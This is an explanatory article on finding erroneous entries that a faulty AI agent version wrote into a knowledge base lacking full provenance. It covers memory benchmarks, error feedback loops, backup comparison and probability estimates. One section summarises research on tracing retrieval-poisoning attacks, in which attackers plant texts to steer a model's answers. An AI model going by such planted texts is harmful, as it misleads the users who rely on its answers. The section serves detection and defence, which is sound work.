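# Finding erroneous agent-written entries in knowledge bases without complete provenance

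## The problem: wrong entries whose author was never recorded

A knowledge base is any store of statements that people or software later read as fact, such as a set of help articles, a company wiki or a file of customer records. Each separately stored item, such as an article, a field value or a note, is an entry. AI agents are programs in which a language model works through a task in several steps and calls tools such as a search engine or a database. Agents now write entries alongside people, and they also keep their own knowledge bases of long-term memories, which they read in later sessions.

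Organisations often change their agents by swapping the model, rewording the prompt, adding a tool or altering a setting. Each combination that goes live counts as one agent version. Sometimes a version turns out to be faulty. It may have misread a field or filled gaps in its sources with guesses. Switching it off is easier than finding the entries it wrote, which requires provenance, the record of who or what wrote each entry, when, with which version and from which source. In many knowledge bases, that record is partial or absent.

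In a hypothetical case, a software company has a support knowledge base of 50,000 entries, including help articles, notes on customer accounts, and facts that its support agent stored for later use. The company learns that one version of the agent, live for six weeks, wrote wrong statements. Those six weeks are the exposure window, the period in which the faulty version could have written to the knowledge base. During it, 12,000 entries were last modified. People were also editing entries in those weeks, so the company does not know how many of the 12,000 came from the faulty version. It also does not know how many are wrong. Reading them all at five minutes each would take 1,000 hours and would not guarantee that the other 38,000 are free of wrong statements.

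### How agents write entries

One way agents create entries is by extracting them from conversations. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu et al., 2026) describes how memory systems usually do this. The system picks out information from a dialogue that seems likely to stay true (a job title, a friend's name, a taste in food) and stores each item as a short plain-text entry with some metadata. When a later conversation contradicts an entry, the system should modify or delete it. To answer a question, the system retrieves the entries that seem relevant and adds them to the model's prompt. An agent that keeps notes on customers can work the same way.

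Agents also draft longer pages from source material, such as a help article from a batch of solved support tickets. A single instruction can then change several entries. In the research wikis described in *Beyond Memory* (Moreira and Sweet, 2026), one "ingest" operation files or updates a page, repairs the links to and from it, updates the index and appends a line to a log.

The third route is updating fields in existing records, where a mistake can erase a correct value. CJ Combs, an AI consultant, described such a case from 2026 in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* A cleaning company's employees upload a form when they finish a job, and an agent decides whether the form updates an existing record or becomes a new one. If it decides wrongly, it can overwrite a good record, and Combs warned that the resulting timeline could be inaccurate enough to affect payouts. He later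 added a second agent that collects new records in a temporary buffer. When this agent catches duplicates or other signs of overwriting, an employee gets a notice and can undo the change. Combs described a risk and gave no count of lost records. To recover a value overwritten before the buffer was installed, the company would need a backup or an edit history.

### What a full record holds, and what usually goes missing

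A full provenance record lists, for every change to an entry, the writer and the identity it acted under, the time, the agent version, the source, the other entries used to write the text, and any later edits by people. Researchers have proposed formats for much of this. In *MemLineage* (2026), every memory entry has five fields: the writer, a checksum of the source data, a checksum of the context at the time of writing, a trust level and a list of parent entries. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026), which concerns AI systems for scientific research, has a longer list that includes model versions, prompts and human edits, so that old results can be traced to the version that produced them.

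*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 435 works on agents whose stored state shapes their later behaviour. It models an entry as eight fields, including its content, origin, scope and the permission behind it. According to the review, most memory systems explicitly represent only the content, and a system that discards the other fields cannot recover them afterwards.

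Shared accounts are probably the biggest obstacle to attributing entries. A service account is a login for programs, and several agents and scripts may use the same one. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Of their organisations, 43% ran agents under shared or generic service accounts, 31% let agents act under a human user's identity, and 36% gave agents dedicated identities. These figures overlap because organisations often mix the arrangements. Only 32% could "very clearly" distinguish the actions of agents from those of people.

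The remaining 68% became the headline of the press release, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). The headline drops the word "very", although the 68% includes everyone who gave a less confident answer than "very clearly". In the same survey, 69% of respondents agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the context or person that set them off, including the 25% of all respondents who agreed strongly. The sample is small, and Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The figures do support the claim that only a minority of organizations have unambiguous attribution.

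Dates can also mislead, because many systems keep only one last-modified date per entry and overwrite it with each save. Suppose the faulty version wrote a help article in its second week and a colleague corrected a typo two months later. The article's date now falls outside the six-week exposure window, so the article is not among the 12,000. A sound article from three years ago is included because a script changed its category label during those six weeks.

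A log may also name the agent but not its version. For example, "support-bot" can refer to four different prompts and two models. Even careful schemes can have this gap. Moreira and Sweet's wiki template requires each log entry to open with a line naming the human and the tool they used, and it saves each entry as a separate commit in a version-control system, so the history shows who added what. That line distinguishes one person's work in two different coding assistants, but it doesn't record the model or the prompt.

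Merging does more damage because it affects the text as well as the label. To save space, memory systems condense several entries into a summary. Ding and colleagues point out that a summary can do well on tests of recall while dropping its source attributions. Suppose the invented company's agent merges three notes about one customer, one written by a person, one by a sound version of the agent and one by the faulty version. The result is one entry with one author and one date. Correcting the original note may not help, since the merged copy can keep the old value.

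Human edits to agent text also mix authorship. If an employee rewrites the opening of an agent's draft and leaves the rest, the system lists the employee as the last editor. An agent's citations can mislead too. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) distinguishes memories that lack support from valid ones with incomplete citations.

### Did an agent write it, which version, and is it wrong?

These three questions rest on different evidence, and an organisation can often answer one while the other two stay open. Finding the faulty version's entries, for example, is not the same as finding the wrong ones.

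An entry can be shown to be wrong without knowing who wrote it. For example, a help article might give customers 30 days to claim a refund, while the finance department's policy document gives 14. If the company treats the policy document as its system of record for refunds, meaning its authoritative source, then the article is wrong whether an agent or a person wrote it.

It can be clear that an agent wrote an entry but unclear which version wrote it or whether it is correct. For example, a note on a customer's account comes from a login that only agents use, but four versions of the agent used that login, and the note describes a phone call that nobody recorded.

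The company's release history shows that only one agent version was live on the day a certain article was created. If an agent wrote the article, it was that version. The release history can't establish whether an agent or one of the human editors wrote it, or whether the content is right.

Research on provenance makes a similar distinction. W3C PROV is a web standard for recording the people, programs and activities behind a piece of data. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out that such a record shows what a system ran, but not why a claim is correct. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, distinguish what influenced an output from what supports it. Their example is a false memory, which can cause an agent to act even though it isn't evidence for anything.

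Confusing authorship with truth leads to deleting good entries and keeping bad ones. If one in five of the faulty version's entries is wrong, deleting everything it wrote removes four good entries for each bad one. It also leaves in place every wrong entry written by a person or an earlier version. Authorship is still useful because checking a statement against evidence is slow and sometimes impossible, while clues to authorship are easy to gather and can help the checkers decide where to start. If the company could test all 50,000 statements without effort, it would hardly need to know who wrote them, except to stop the same fault from recurring.

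### Kinds of error

Entries can be wrong in several ways, and these leave different traces. An invented entry has no source. In a web-scraping project that Moreira and Sweet describe, an agent that could not find evidence on a page answered from its training data and labelled the source as "Prior knowledge". An invented statement may happen to be true, which makes it harder to spot, but it still has no evidence behind it.

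A distorted entry misrepresents its source. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a user says that a new fascination with parrots has made them reconsider an earlier dislike, and the memory system stores the dislike.

Entries that combine true facts into an unsupported claim are harder to catch. For example, a software update goes out on Monday, customers report failed logins the same day, and a help article later blames the update. A checker who looks up the update and the failed logins will confirm that both happened, but will find no evidence that one caused the other.

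An outdated entry was correct when it was written, but nobody revised it after, for example, a price changed or a customer moved. Finally, duplicates may both be accurate when they are written. They cause harm when somebody corrects one copy and readers keep finding the other, or when one job has two records and someone pays for both, as could happen with the cleaning company's forms.

Omissions are not on this list because a fact that an agent failed to store leaves no entry to find. They still matter, because a correct entry becomes outdated when an agent fails to record a change.

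### How often agents write wrong entries

Chen and colleagues built HaluMem to measure errors at the moment of writing, whereas most earlier tests of agent memory scored only the final answers to questions. They generated 20 fictional users and 30,073 rounds of dialogue, with a reference list of 14,948 facts that a memory system should store. They also planted distractors, which are false statements that the assistant makes and the user never confirms. A language model, GPT-4o, graded the results. Human annotators who checked 700 of the dialogue sessions rated 95.70% correct. The researchers could not measure extraction for Zep, which lacks the necessary interface. The results for this dataset, in per cent, were as follows:

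| Memory system | Reference facts stored | Accuracy of all stored entries | Updates made correctly | Updates missed | Updates made wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.91 | 60.86 | 25.50 | 74.02 | 0.45 |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.28 | 61.86 | 24.50 | 75.24 | 0.26 |
| Memobase | 14.55 | 32.29 | 5.20 | 94.25 | 0.55 |
| MemOS | 74.07 | 59.55 | 62.11 | 37.48 | 0.42 |
| Supermemory | 41.53 | 60.83 | 16.37 | 82.47 | 1.15 |
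| Zep | – | – | 47.28 | 52.31 | 0.42 |

No system's stored entries reached 62% accuracy. Mem0 stored 16,291 entries, and the 10,556 that matched something on the reference list scored 86.26%. Given Mem0's overall accuracy, the other 5,735 would have scored about 14%, and the same calculation for MemOS gives almost the same figure. Both systems were therefore mostly accurate when they recorded a reference fact, and most of their errors were in the other entries. However, four of the five systems with extraction results stored fewer than half of the reference facts.

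The systems typically failed at updates by not making them. Five of the six missed more than half of the changes they should have made, which would leave outdated entries in a live knowledge base. The share of wrong updates was very low, but Chen and colleagues caution against taking this as reassurance. A system that never stored the old fact has nothing to update, so few cases got far enough to go wrong. On a second dataset, which pads each user's history with irrelevant dialogue to about a million tokens (word fragments), accuracy fell to between 25.61% and 46.01%.

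Newer systems do better on the same benchmark, by their developers' own measurements. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) reports 72.00% accuracy for MOSAIC on the shorter dataset, though MOSAIC still trailed MemOS on updates there. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) reports that a system that checks each change to memory still missed 48.64% of the required updates. None of these numbers transfers directly to the invented company, because the benchmark's dialogues are synthetic and personal, and an agent that drafts help articles from tickets has other sources and other ways to fail. But the results do make it unsafe to assume that an agent version without a known fault wrote only correct entries.

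### What saved evidence makes possible

Ding and colleagues argue that when a system keeps no record linking its stored entries to its actions, an audit amounts to "after-the-fact guessing" about which entry caused a given behaviour. They take this argument from an earlier critique of memory software, and nobody has measured how inaccurate the guesses are. Their counts suggest that the field has paid little attention to the problem. Of the 435 works in their collection, 269 deal with retrieving stored state, 88 with auditing it, and 27 offer any means of rolling it back. They call the collection a scoped map and don't claim that it is complete.

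In the web-scraping project, by contrast, two researchers and their coding agents kept a wiki of experiments that preserved a summary of every run with the answer to each question. During a test, one researcher noticed the "Prior knowledge" label and began to doubt earlier results. The software had been counting any response as an answer, including hedges such as "not visible on this page". The wiki had recorded 20 answers out of 20 for each of two earlier experiments. The researcher filtered the saved summaries for hedging phrases, without repeating the experiments, and the scores dropped to 14 and 12. After a fix to the software, new runs scored 18 each. The wiki still holds the original claims beside the corrected ones.

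The audit was small, covering 40 answers in a private project that outsiders cannot inspect. The filter could catch only answers that hedged, so it would have missed a confident invention. Still, the researcher could test the old claims because the underlying answers had survived. The author's name alone would not have been enough, since a log line with a name and a date would not show that six of the 20 answers were hedges.

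## First steps: stop the writing, save the traces, study the known errors

When a company discovers a faulty agent version, its most urgent tasks are to stop the errors from spreading and to save the records that will help find them. Correcting entries can usually wait a few days. If a wrong entry is doing serious harm, someone should copy it before editing, because the wrong text is evidence.

### The order of work

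The company should first stop the faulty version from writing. Removing its permission to write to the knowledge base is safer than only moving users to another version, because scheduled jobs and queued tasks can keep running with the old settings. If several agents share one service account, this will stop the sound agents too, but most of them should pause anyway. The company should also save the faulty version's prompt, model name, tool list and settings, in case investigators want to reproduce its behaviour.

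The next task is to stop the other agents from writing conclusions they drew from the knowledge base. Suppose the faulty version wrote a help article that gives customers 30 days to claim a refund instead of 14. An agent without the fault reads the article and saves a refund deadline on a customer's account. That note is also wrong, but it has a different author and a later date, and nothing links it to the article. Agents can still record facts from outside the knowledge base, such as a new address that a customer typed into a form.

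Once agents have stopped writing to the knowledge base, the company should save a full copy of it, including its metadata, edit history and search index. It should keep this copy where no agent can change it and run tests on a second copy, because tests on the live system can change dates and add entries.

Extending log retention is urgent because many systems delete their oldest log records automatically. If the company discovers the fault on the last day of the six-week exposure window and its database log goes back 30 days, the first 12 days of the window are already missing, and another day of records is lost each day. Changing a retention setting or exporting a log is usually quick, so a second person can do it while the first shuts off the writers. Conversation transcripts may contain personal data that the company has promised to delete by a certain date, so whoever is responsible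 for privacy needs to agree to the extension.

### Why delay makes errors harder to undo

An agent that reads its own entries can copy an error from one entry into the next. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this loop experimentally in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*. They invented a company and a financial figure for it, so that no language model could know the answer from its training. The knowledge base started with ten entries about the figure, and in the main test nine of them gave a false value that differed from the true one by a single digit.

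At each step, a program picked eight entries at random, gave them to a language model with a plain question about the figure, and saved the answer as a new entry. The program never deleted anything, so after 150 steps the knowledge base held 160 entries. The researchers ran five models three times each, with a different invented topic each time.

The 15 runs split into two groups instead of clustering around one error rate. Eight ended with at most 31% false entries, and seven ended with more than half false, including six with about 94% or more. In a larger set of 220 runs, 173 ended with mostly false entries. Only 3.6% of the 220 fell in the gap between the two groups, compared with the 20.6% expected from an even spread.

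The split arises because a model is more likely to repeat the false value when more of the entries it reads contain that value. Each wrong answer adds a false entry, which makes the next selection of eight worse, and each right answer makes it better. Two runs of gemma-3-27b began with seven false entries among the first eight. In one run the model answered correctly anyway, and the knowledge base ended 7% false. In the other it repeated the false value, and the knowledge base ended 99% false. The researchers also replaced the model with a program that gave the false value 30% of the time, whatever it read. More than a third of those runs ended in the middle range, so the split depends on how the model responds to what it reads.

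Whether the share of false entries had risen or fallen after two steps predicted the outcome in 12 of the 15 runs, and waiting until step 30 did not improve the prediction. The researchers could not explain why the outcome depends so heavily on the first few steps.

They then tested a limited budget for checking. At a fixed number of steps, the program saved a true entry instead of the model's answer. The share of runs that ended mostly false depended on when those steps came:

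| True entries added | All at the start | Spread evenly | All at the end | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% | 47% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% | 47% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% | 47% |

Much of this is arithmetic. If the knowledge base has ten entries at the start, nine of them false, adding 15 true entries lowers the false share from 90% to 36%. Adding the same 15 at the end, when there are already 145 entries, lowers the false share by less than a tenth of its value.

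Each percentage in the table comes from 15 runs, so a single run moves it by almost seven points. The researchers had set a target in advance that 15 early checks should lower the share of mostly false runs by at least 33 points, but the drop was 27. The order of the three schedules is more reliable than the sizes of the gaps between them, because it held for all five models and in a repeat with 220 runs per schedule.

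The experiment differs from a real support knowledge base in several ways, most importantly because real search doesn't pick entries at random. When the researchers used a search that ranks entries by similarity to the question, the share of runs that ended mostly false fell from 53% to 3% if one entry in ten was false at the start, but rose from roughly 90% to 100% if nine in ten were. Ranked search kept returning the same entries, which pushed each run further towards the side on which it began. This is reassuring for topics with many sound entries and one bad one. However, a company may have only one article on a topic, and if that article is wrong, every entry on the topic is wrong.

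Testing with invented facts may also exaggerate the danger. In a test with 36 real capitals, when all eight entries gave the same false capital, models repeated it 71% of the time for the third they knew least well and 41% for the third they knew best. With invented facts, they repeated the false value every time. A company's refund rules and customer accounts are probably closer to the invented facts, because a model is unlikely to have learned them in training. The results also don't cover agents that overwrite or delete entries, and Chen, Chen and colleagues make no claim about how often such loops occur in practice.

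Even with these limits, the experiments are a good reason to stop agents from writing back what they read, and to check first the topics they read and write about most. They also rule out one safeguard, a filter that accepts only entries agreeing with the majority already stored. When the researchers added this filter, every model ended with about 99% false entries in the runs that started with mostly false ones, because the filter rejected the corrections.

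### Which traces survive and what each can prove

The best evidence is a recording of the agent's whole run, including its instructions, searches, retrieved documents, tool calls and memory operations. Few of the systems that Wang and colleagues surveyed report any protection of such recordings against later changes, which is another reason to export them to storage that agents cannot write to. Companies without full recordings can often combine partial ones:

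| Trace | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment and feature-flag logs | Which version was live at a given time, and for which users | Whether that version wrote a particular entry |
| Database change logs | The time and account of each write, and often the old and new values | Which agent or version used a shared account |
| Backups | The text of each entry on the backup date | Who changed it, and any text that came and went between two backups |
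| Model-provider usage logs | When the company called a model, which model it was, and how much text came back | What the text was, unless somebody stored it |
| Conversation transcripts | What the agent read and, if they include tool calls, what it wrote | Entries from scheduled jobs that involved no conversation |
| Search-index dates | When the search engine first or last processed an entry | Who wrote it; a full rebuild of the index may also have reset the dates |

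A feature flag is a switch that turns on a version for some users without a new release. Its log is useful because two versions can be live on the same day. If the faulty version handled only one in ten conversations during its first week, most agent-written entries from that week probably came from another version.

Combining traces can answer questions that no single trace can. For example, the help article's last-modified date moved out of the exposure window when a colleague corrected a typo. The article is missing from a backup made before the window but present in one made at the end, so it was created during those six weeks. The search index first processed it on a Tuesday afternoon, and the usage log lists a long response from the faulty version's model a minute earlier, so an agent probably wrote it. If a transcript contains the tool call that saved the article, the company can be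 almost certain.

Transcripts and change logs are the most urgent to save because they contain details that nobody can reconstruct. Backups and deployment logs tend to last longer, but it is worth checking that no backup from before the exposure window is due for deletion.

### Tracing a bad answer to the entry behind it

Most companies learn of a faulty version through complaints, so they start with a few known errors. Tools that scan data for errors can find more, but according to *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026), they typically identify potential errors rather than their root causes. Complaints are often about an answer from the support agent, so the company has to work out which entry led to it.

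Someone should first confirm that the answer was wrong, since customers can be mistaken. Asking the agent again may not reproduce the mistake, so one correct answer doesn't show that the entries are sound. Chen, Chen and colleagues asked four models each question eight times, each time with a new random selection of entries from a knowledge base in which 90% of the entries were false. The models were right on 13% to 23% of single attempts, but they were right at least once in eight attempts for 63% to 75% of the questions.

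If the transcript lists the entries that the agent retrieved, there may be only five or ten to read. If not, a method called RAGForensics can narrow the search. The name refers to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds relevant texts and passes them to a language model to answer from. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, designed it to find texts that an attacker has planted. It starts from the user's question and the wrong answer:

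1. The system's own search engine retrieves the five entries most relevant to the question.
2. A language model looks at each entry separately and judges whether it would lead a reader to the wrong answer. The prompt tells the model to ignore whether the entry is true.
3. The program sets aside the entries that the model marked and searches again, so that others take their place.
4. It stops when it has found at least five entries that the model did not mark.

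Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested it with three kinds of attack on three question-answering datasets, collecting 50 wrong answers for each combination. It correctly judged 97.4% to 99.6% of the texts. It missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly marked at most 2.7% of the harmless ones. A simpler method, asking the answering model which texts it had used, missed up to a third of the planted texts.

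Those figures are probably too optimistic for honest mistakes. In the experiments, an attacker wrote each planted text to match one question and produce one particular wrong answer. An agent's error may be vague, or may cause trouble only in combination with another entry. The researchers say that RAGForensics cannot trace attacks that produce random wrong answers. A later method by some of the same researchers, RAGOrigin, also measures how well each entry matches the question and how much it contributes to the wrong answer. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), which introduces RAGOrigin, reports that RAGForensics fails when an attacker disguises the link between text and answer. The paper tests RAGOrigin on fifteen attacks and up to 16.7 million texts, but again only on planted texts.

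RAGForensics also offers a way to recognise errors that don't come from the knowledge base. The company removes the marked entries from a copy of the knowledge base and asks the question again. If it gets the same wrong answer, the model's training is a more likely cause than the entries.

A marked entry still needs checking against evidence. The language model marks entries without assessing whether they are true, so it can mark an article that is correct for one price plan but led the agent to a wrong answer about another.

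### Looking for what the known errors have in common

Correcting each traced entry and closing the complaint can leave other errors in the knowledge base. Wang, Meliou and Wu describe this problem at a large US wireless provider, where staff often set up the discount rules for corporate customers incorrectly. The call centres corrected one bill at a time. Errors nobody reported stayed in the database, and their cause became harder to trace as later updates changed the data.

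*Data X-Ray* (Wang, Dong and Meliou, 2015) presents a method for finding groups of errors that may share a cause. It describes each statement by properties such as its source, its subject and the type of value it contains. Given statements already labelled right or wrong, it searches for the combination of properties that best accounts for the wrong ones. It favours explanations that use few properties, and properties that have a high error rate and are shared by few correct statements.

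The researchers applied the method to two billion facts in Knowledge Vault, a collection that Google's software extracted from web pages. One group contained about 600 facts from a football website, all with the value "Feb 18, 1986" and all wrong. After reading three to five of them, a person could see that the site's owner had given every player the same date of birth. Another group had about 700,000 entries with the value "baseball coach", and 90% were wrong because the software had treated coaches of every sport as baseball coaches. People still had to identify these causes themselves, but the method gave them small sets of examples in which the cause was easy to see.

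If a database change log survives, a company can sometimes trace the errors to a single update. *QFix* (Wang, Meliou and Wu, 2016) starts with an old copy of the database, the log of changes since then, and a few complaints that include the correct values. It looks for the smallest change to the logged updates that would have produced those values. In the paper's example, an accountant means to apply a 30% tax rate to incomes of at least $87,500 but types 85,700. Two wrong tax bills are enough to find the update with the swapped digits. Rerunning the corrected update would also fix any wrong bills that nobody had reported.

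In tests on synthetic data with up to 75% of the errors hidden from it, the QFix program could still repair the data when the faulty update was recent, but its repairs were less accurate when the update was old. QFix handles only simple database updates and assumes every reported error is real, so it may help with an agent that changed thousands of account fields by a rule, but not with one that wrote articles. The same approach can work by hand for articles: if one tool call wrote a bad article, someone can look up everything else the agent changed in the same run.

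### An example with 30 known errors

Suppose the invented company has confirmed 30 wrong entries, counting each entry once no matter how many customers complained about it. The investigators notice three common traits. Some entries are in the billing category, some were last modified in the exposure window, and some have a template line showing that an agent drafted them from solved support tickets.

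| Trait | Known errors with the trait | Share of all 50,000 entries | Share of the 2,000 most-read entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing category | 21 of 30 (70%) | 10% | 65% |
| Last modified in the exposure window | 24 of 30 (80%) | 24% | 35% |
| Drafted from solved tickets | 18 of 30 (60%) | 6% | 15% |

Billing entries are seven times as common among the 30 known errors as in the whole knowledge base, but this reflects what customers read more than what the agent got wrong. All 30 errors are among the 2,000 most-read entries, and most of the heavily read entries are about billing. Known errors tend to be in heavily read entries because people report the errors they come across, while an error in an article that nobody opens can go unreported for years.

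The other two traits are still overrepresented after this correction. Entries last modified in the exposure window are more than twice as common among the known errors as among the most-read entries, and entries drafted from tickets are four times as common.

All 18 of the ticket-drafted errors were also last modified in the window. Among the 2,000 most-read entries, 120 have both traits, so at least 15% of that group are wrong, compared with at least 1.5% of the most-read entries overall. The real figures could be much higher because nobody has checked the entries without complaints, so someone should read some of the other 102. Checking a handful was enough in Knowledge Vault because nearly every fact in those groups was wrong. In a group where only 15% are wrong, five random checks would find no errors 44% of the time, so 20 or 30 checks would be more sensible.

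If those checks reveal more errors, the company can search the whole knowledge base for entries with both traits. Suppose it finds 900. At five minutes each, reading them would take 75 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for all 12,000 entries from the window. These 900 are the start of a suspect set, the entries to check further based on the clues so far.

The two traits don't account for the other 12 known errors. Six were last modified in the window but not drafted from tickets, so the faulty version may have had more than one fault. The other six were last modified outside the window. Later edits may have changed their dates, or people and other agent versions may have written them.

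Matching on readership removes only part of the reporting bias. Customers have more reason to complain about a charge that is too high than one that is too low. They also never see internal notes on their accounts, so a fault that affected only those notes might produce no complaints. The 30 reports are a good guide to where to look first, but estimating how many errors exist will require a random sample.

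## Narrowing the search by time

Text that existed before the faulty version went live, or that first appeared after its last write, must have another author. A program can check this for all 50,000 entries before anyone reads them, but it needs dates for both the agent versions and the entries, and both sets often contain mistakes.

### Building a timeline of agent versions

1. List every change that could have altered what the agents wrote, including new models, prompts, tools, settings and software libraries.
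2. Give each version a row with its start, its end, its share of conversations and the accounts it used. Put all times in UTC, the international reference time. In the running example, the faulty version is number 8, which was live from 15:00 UTC on 2 March 2026 until 15:00 on 13 April. Version 7 handled the remaining conversations during those weeks.
3. Give each entry an interval instead of a single date. If an article is missing from Sunday's backup and the search engine indexed it on Tuesday at noon, someone created it between those two times.
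4. List the versions that were live at any point in each entry's interval. If version 8 is not on the list, it didn't write the text. If it is the only one, then it wrote the text, provided that an agent did. If versions 7 and 8 are both on the list, the entry gets a probability.
5. Test the timeline on entries whose version is certain, for example 50 whose save commands appear in a transcript. If one of them falls outside its version's dates, something in the timeline is wrong.

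Changes to other companies' software are easy to leave off the list. According to the release notes for Mem0, one of the memory systems in the HaluMem benchmark, version 2.0.9 of its library changed how the software identifies the people and things a memory mentions. That version was released on 24 June 2026, and a company that installed it would have had a new agent version without changing its prompt. The update can't have gone live before the release date, but the company needs its own deployment log to see when it did.

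An update can also mark the point where better records begin. From version 2.1.0, Mem0's library attaches the name and version of the calling software to each request. These labels can't distinguish between two prompts running in the same program.

### When creation dates are missing

Before reconstructing dates, the company should look for a second database that kept them. Mem0 stores timestamps and a checksum with each memory and keeps a history log in a separate database. Some designs also keep an old fact in its own entry instead of overwriting it, which preserves its date. *The token efficient memory algorithm*, from Mem0, argues that a memory system should remember both the city a user left and the city they moved to.

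If no such record exists, the best substitute is to compare successive backups. A program matches entries by identifier, since titles change, and compares the text while ignoring formatting and labels. With one backup from just before version 8 went live, one from just after it stopped, and today's copy, these are the main patterns:

| Backup of 2 March | Backup of 13 April | Today | What happened |
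|---|---|---|---|
| No entry | Text A | Text A | Someone or something created the entry in the window |
| No entry | Text A | Text B | The entry dates from the window, and a later edit has moved its last-modified date |
| Text A | Text B | Text B | The text changed in the window |
| Text A | Text A | Text A | The text is older than version 8, even if its last-modified date falls in the window |
| Text A | Text A | Text B | The change came after the window |

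The second row catches the help article whose typo a colleague corrected two months later, and the fourth catches the three-year-old article that a script relabelled. Weekly backups would divide the window into six intervals and show more of the changes that a later save overwrote. This kind of comparison also helps with agents' own memories. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that some teams learned more from listing what changed between two turns of a conversation than from reading ordinary logs, although it gives no measurements.

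Identifiers can also show when an entry was created. Many databases number new entries in order, so if entry 61,200 dates from 14 March and entry 61,300 from 16 March, entry 61,240 was probably created between those dates. Sequential numbers can be slightly out of order if several servers reserve them in blocks. Version 7 of the UUID, a common identifier format, begins with the time in milliseconds, and the default identifiers in the database MongoDB begin with the time in seconds. Version 4 UUIDs are random, so they don't indicate a date. An identifier dates only an entry's creation, so it can't show when a field in an old customer record was changed.

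An entry must have been created by the date it appears in the search index. If the index updates every night, that date is within about a day of when the entry was created. For public help articles, copies in web archives also give a latest possible creation date.

Dates inside an entry's text are much weaker evidence. *FACTWASH* (2026) tested Mem0 on 15 short source texts, which produced 13 stored entries. In five of them the software had turned a relative time such as "yesterday" into a calendar date, and in two it had invented a time. One source was a rumour that Alice had gained admin access after a reorganisation, but the stored entry said that she "was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026". The test is small, but it shows why the company should not use such dates to place entries in the timeline.

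### What makes a window wrong

**Time zones.** The deployment log may use UTC while the knowledge base uses local time. If the invented company is in Chicago, version 8 went live at 15:00 UTC, which is 09:00 local time. An entry stamped 09:30 was saved half an hour later, but a program that compares 09:30 with 15:00 will wrongly place it before the release. The mistake produces a constant gap of whole hours between the times of save commands in transcripts and the timestamps on the entries. Here the gap would shrink from six hours to five on 8 March, when the clocks went forward. At the average rate of writing, a six-hour mistake at one end of the window misplaces only about 70 entries.

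**Delayed writes.** Many agents save memories after the conversation ends. *Agent memory write path*, a blog post by avchauzov, recommends extracting facts after a session ends and merging them later on a schedule. Some entries from version 8's conversations may therefore have dates after 13 April. The company can measure the delays from transcripts and extend the end of the window by the longest one. If version 9's prompt processed a conversation that version 8 had held, the record should name both versions, since either could have introduced the error.

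**Bulk re-imports.** Moving entries to a new system can give all of them the date of the move. Hebb Mind's *LoCoMo*, a page by a competitor of Mem0, cites a user's report that Mem0's platform had stamped old conversations with the current date, causing a very low score on a standard test of conversational memory. In a knowledge base, the sign is hundreds or thousands of entries dated within minutes of each other. A backup from before the import will usually have the original dates.

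Routine maintenance can cause smaller spikes. *Known Issues & Patches*, by the developer norrishuang, describes a maintenance run in Mem0 that made hundreds of calls to add and delete memories. When such a run replaces several old entries with a merged one, the new entry takes the date of the merge, even if all its content is older.

**Restored backups.** If the company restored its knowledge base from a three-day-old backup during the window, it lost everything written in those three days. The signs are a gap in the dates, a jump in the sequential numbers, and search results that lead to missing entries. Restoring a backup can also bring back errors that someone has already fixed, so the company should repeat its search after any restoration, including one during the clean-up.

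**Later human edits.** If backups show that an entry's text appeared during the window but its last-modified date is later, a person or script has probably edited the entry since. The company can compare the backup with the current text line by line and date each passage separately. If an employee rewrote only the first of five paragraphs, the other four still need checking.

Because the rollout was staged, versions 7 and 8 were both writing for most of the window, often within the same minute. Even an exact date can't show which of them wrote an entry during that overlap. The flag log records what share of conversations each version handled, which is enough to estimate the probability that each one wrote a given entry.

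### The chance that the faulty version wrote an entry

For an entry that somebody or something wrote at time *t*, the estimate is:

*chance(t)* = *agents' share of all writes at t* × *faulty version's share of agent traffic at t*

Over the whole window, agents made 75% of the writes at the invented company, and version 8 handled 40% of the agent traffic. The chance that version 8 wrote a given entry is therefore 75% × 40% = 30%, or about 3,600 of the 12,000 entries. People, scripts and other agent versions wrote the other 8,400 or so.

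The average hides a large difference between the early and late weeks:

| Week beginning | Entries last modified | Agents' share of writes | Version 8's share of agent traffic | Chance for each entry | Expected entries by version 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 2,000 | 75% | 10% | 7.5% | 150 |
| 9 March | 2,000 | 75% | 20% | 15% | 300 |
| 16 March | 2,000 | 75% | 40% | 30% | 600 |
| 23 March | 2,000 | 75% | 50% | 37.5% | 750 |
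| 30 March | 2,000 | 75% | 60% | 45% | 900 |
| 6 April | 2,000 | 75% | 60% | 45% | 900 |
| Whole window | 12,000 | 75% | 40% | 30% | 3,600 |

Half of the expected 3,600 erroneous entries are in the last two weeks, which contain only a third of the entries. If the company has no better clue, it should start there.

Counting the writes from agents' accounts and from people's accounts in the database change log can give the agents' share. If scripts use the agents' account, their writes have to be subtracted first. The estimated total falls to 3,120 if the agents' share is 65% and rises to 4,080 if it is 85%.

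The formula also assumes that all versions save equally often. If version 8 saved twice as many entries per conversation as version 7, a traffic share of *v* would give it a 2*v* / (1 + *v*) share of agent writes, which is 57% when *v* is 40%. The total across the weeks would then be about 4,900 entries instead of 3,600. The company can check the assumption by counting the save commands in a few hundred transcripts from each version.

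More specific information can replace the averages. Agents draft all articles from solved tickets, so the chance that version 8 wrote one of those is 40%. If the flag assigned whole customers to a version, the chance is zero for notes on customers who never had version 8, unless a job outside the conversations wrote them. For a customer who had version 8 throughout, any note an agent wrote in conversation came from version 8.

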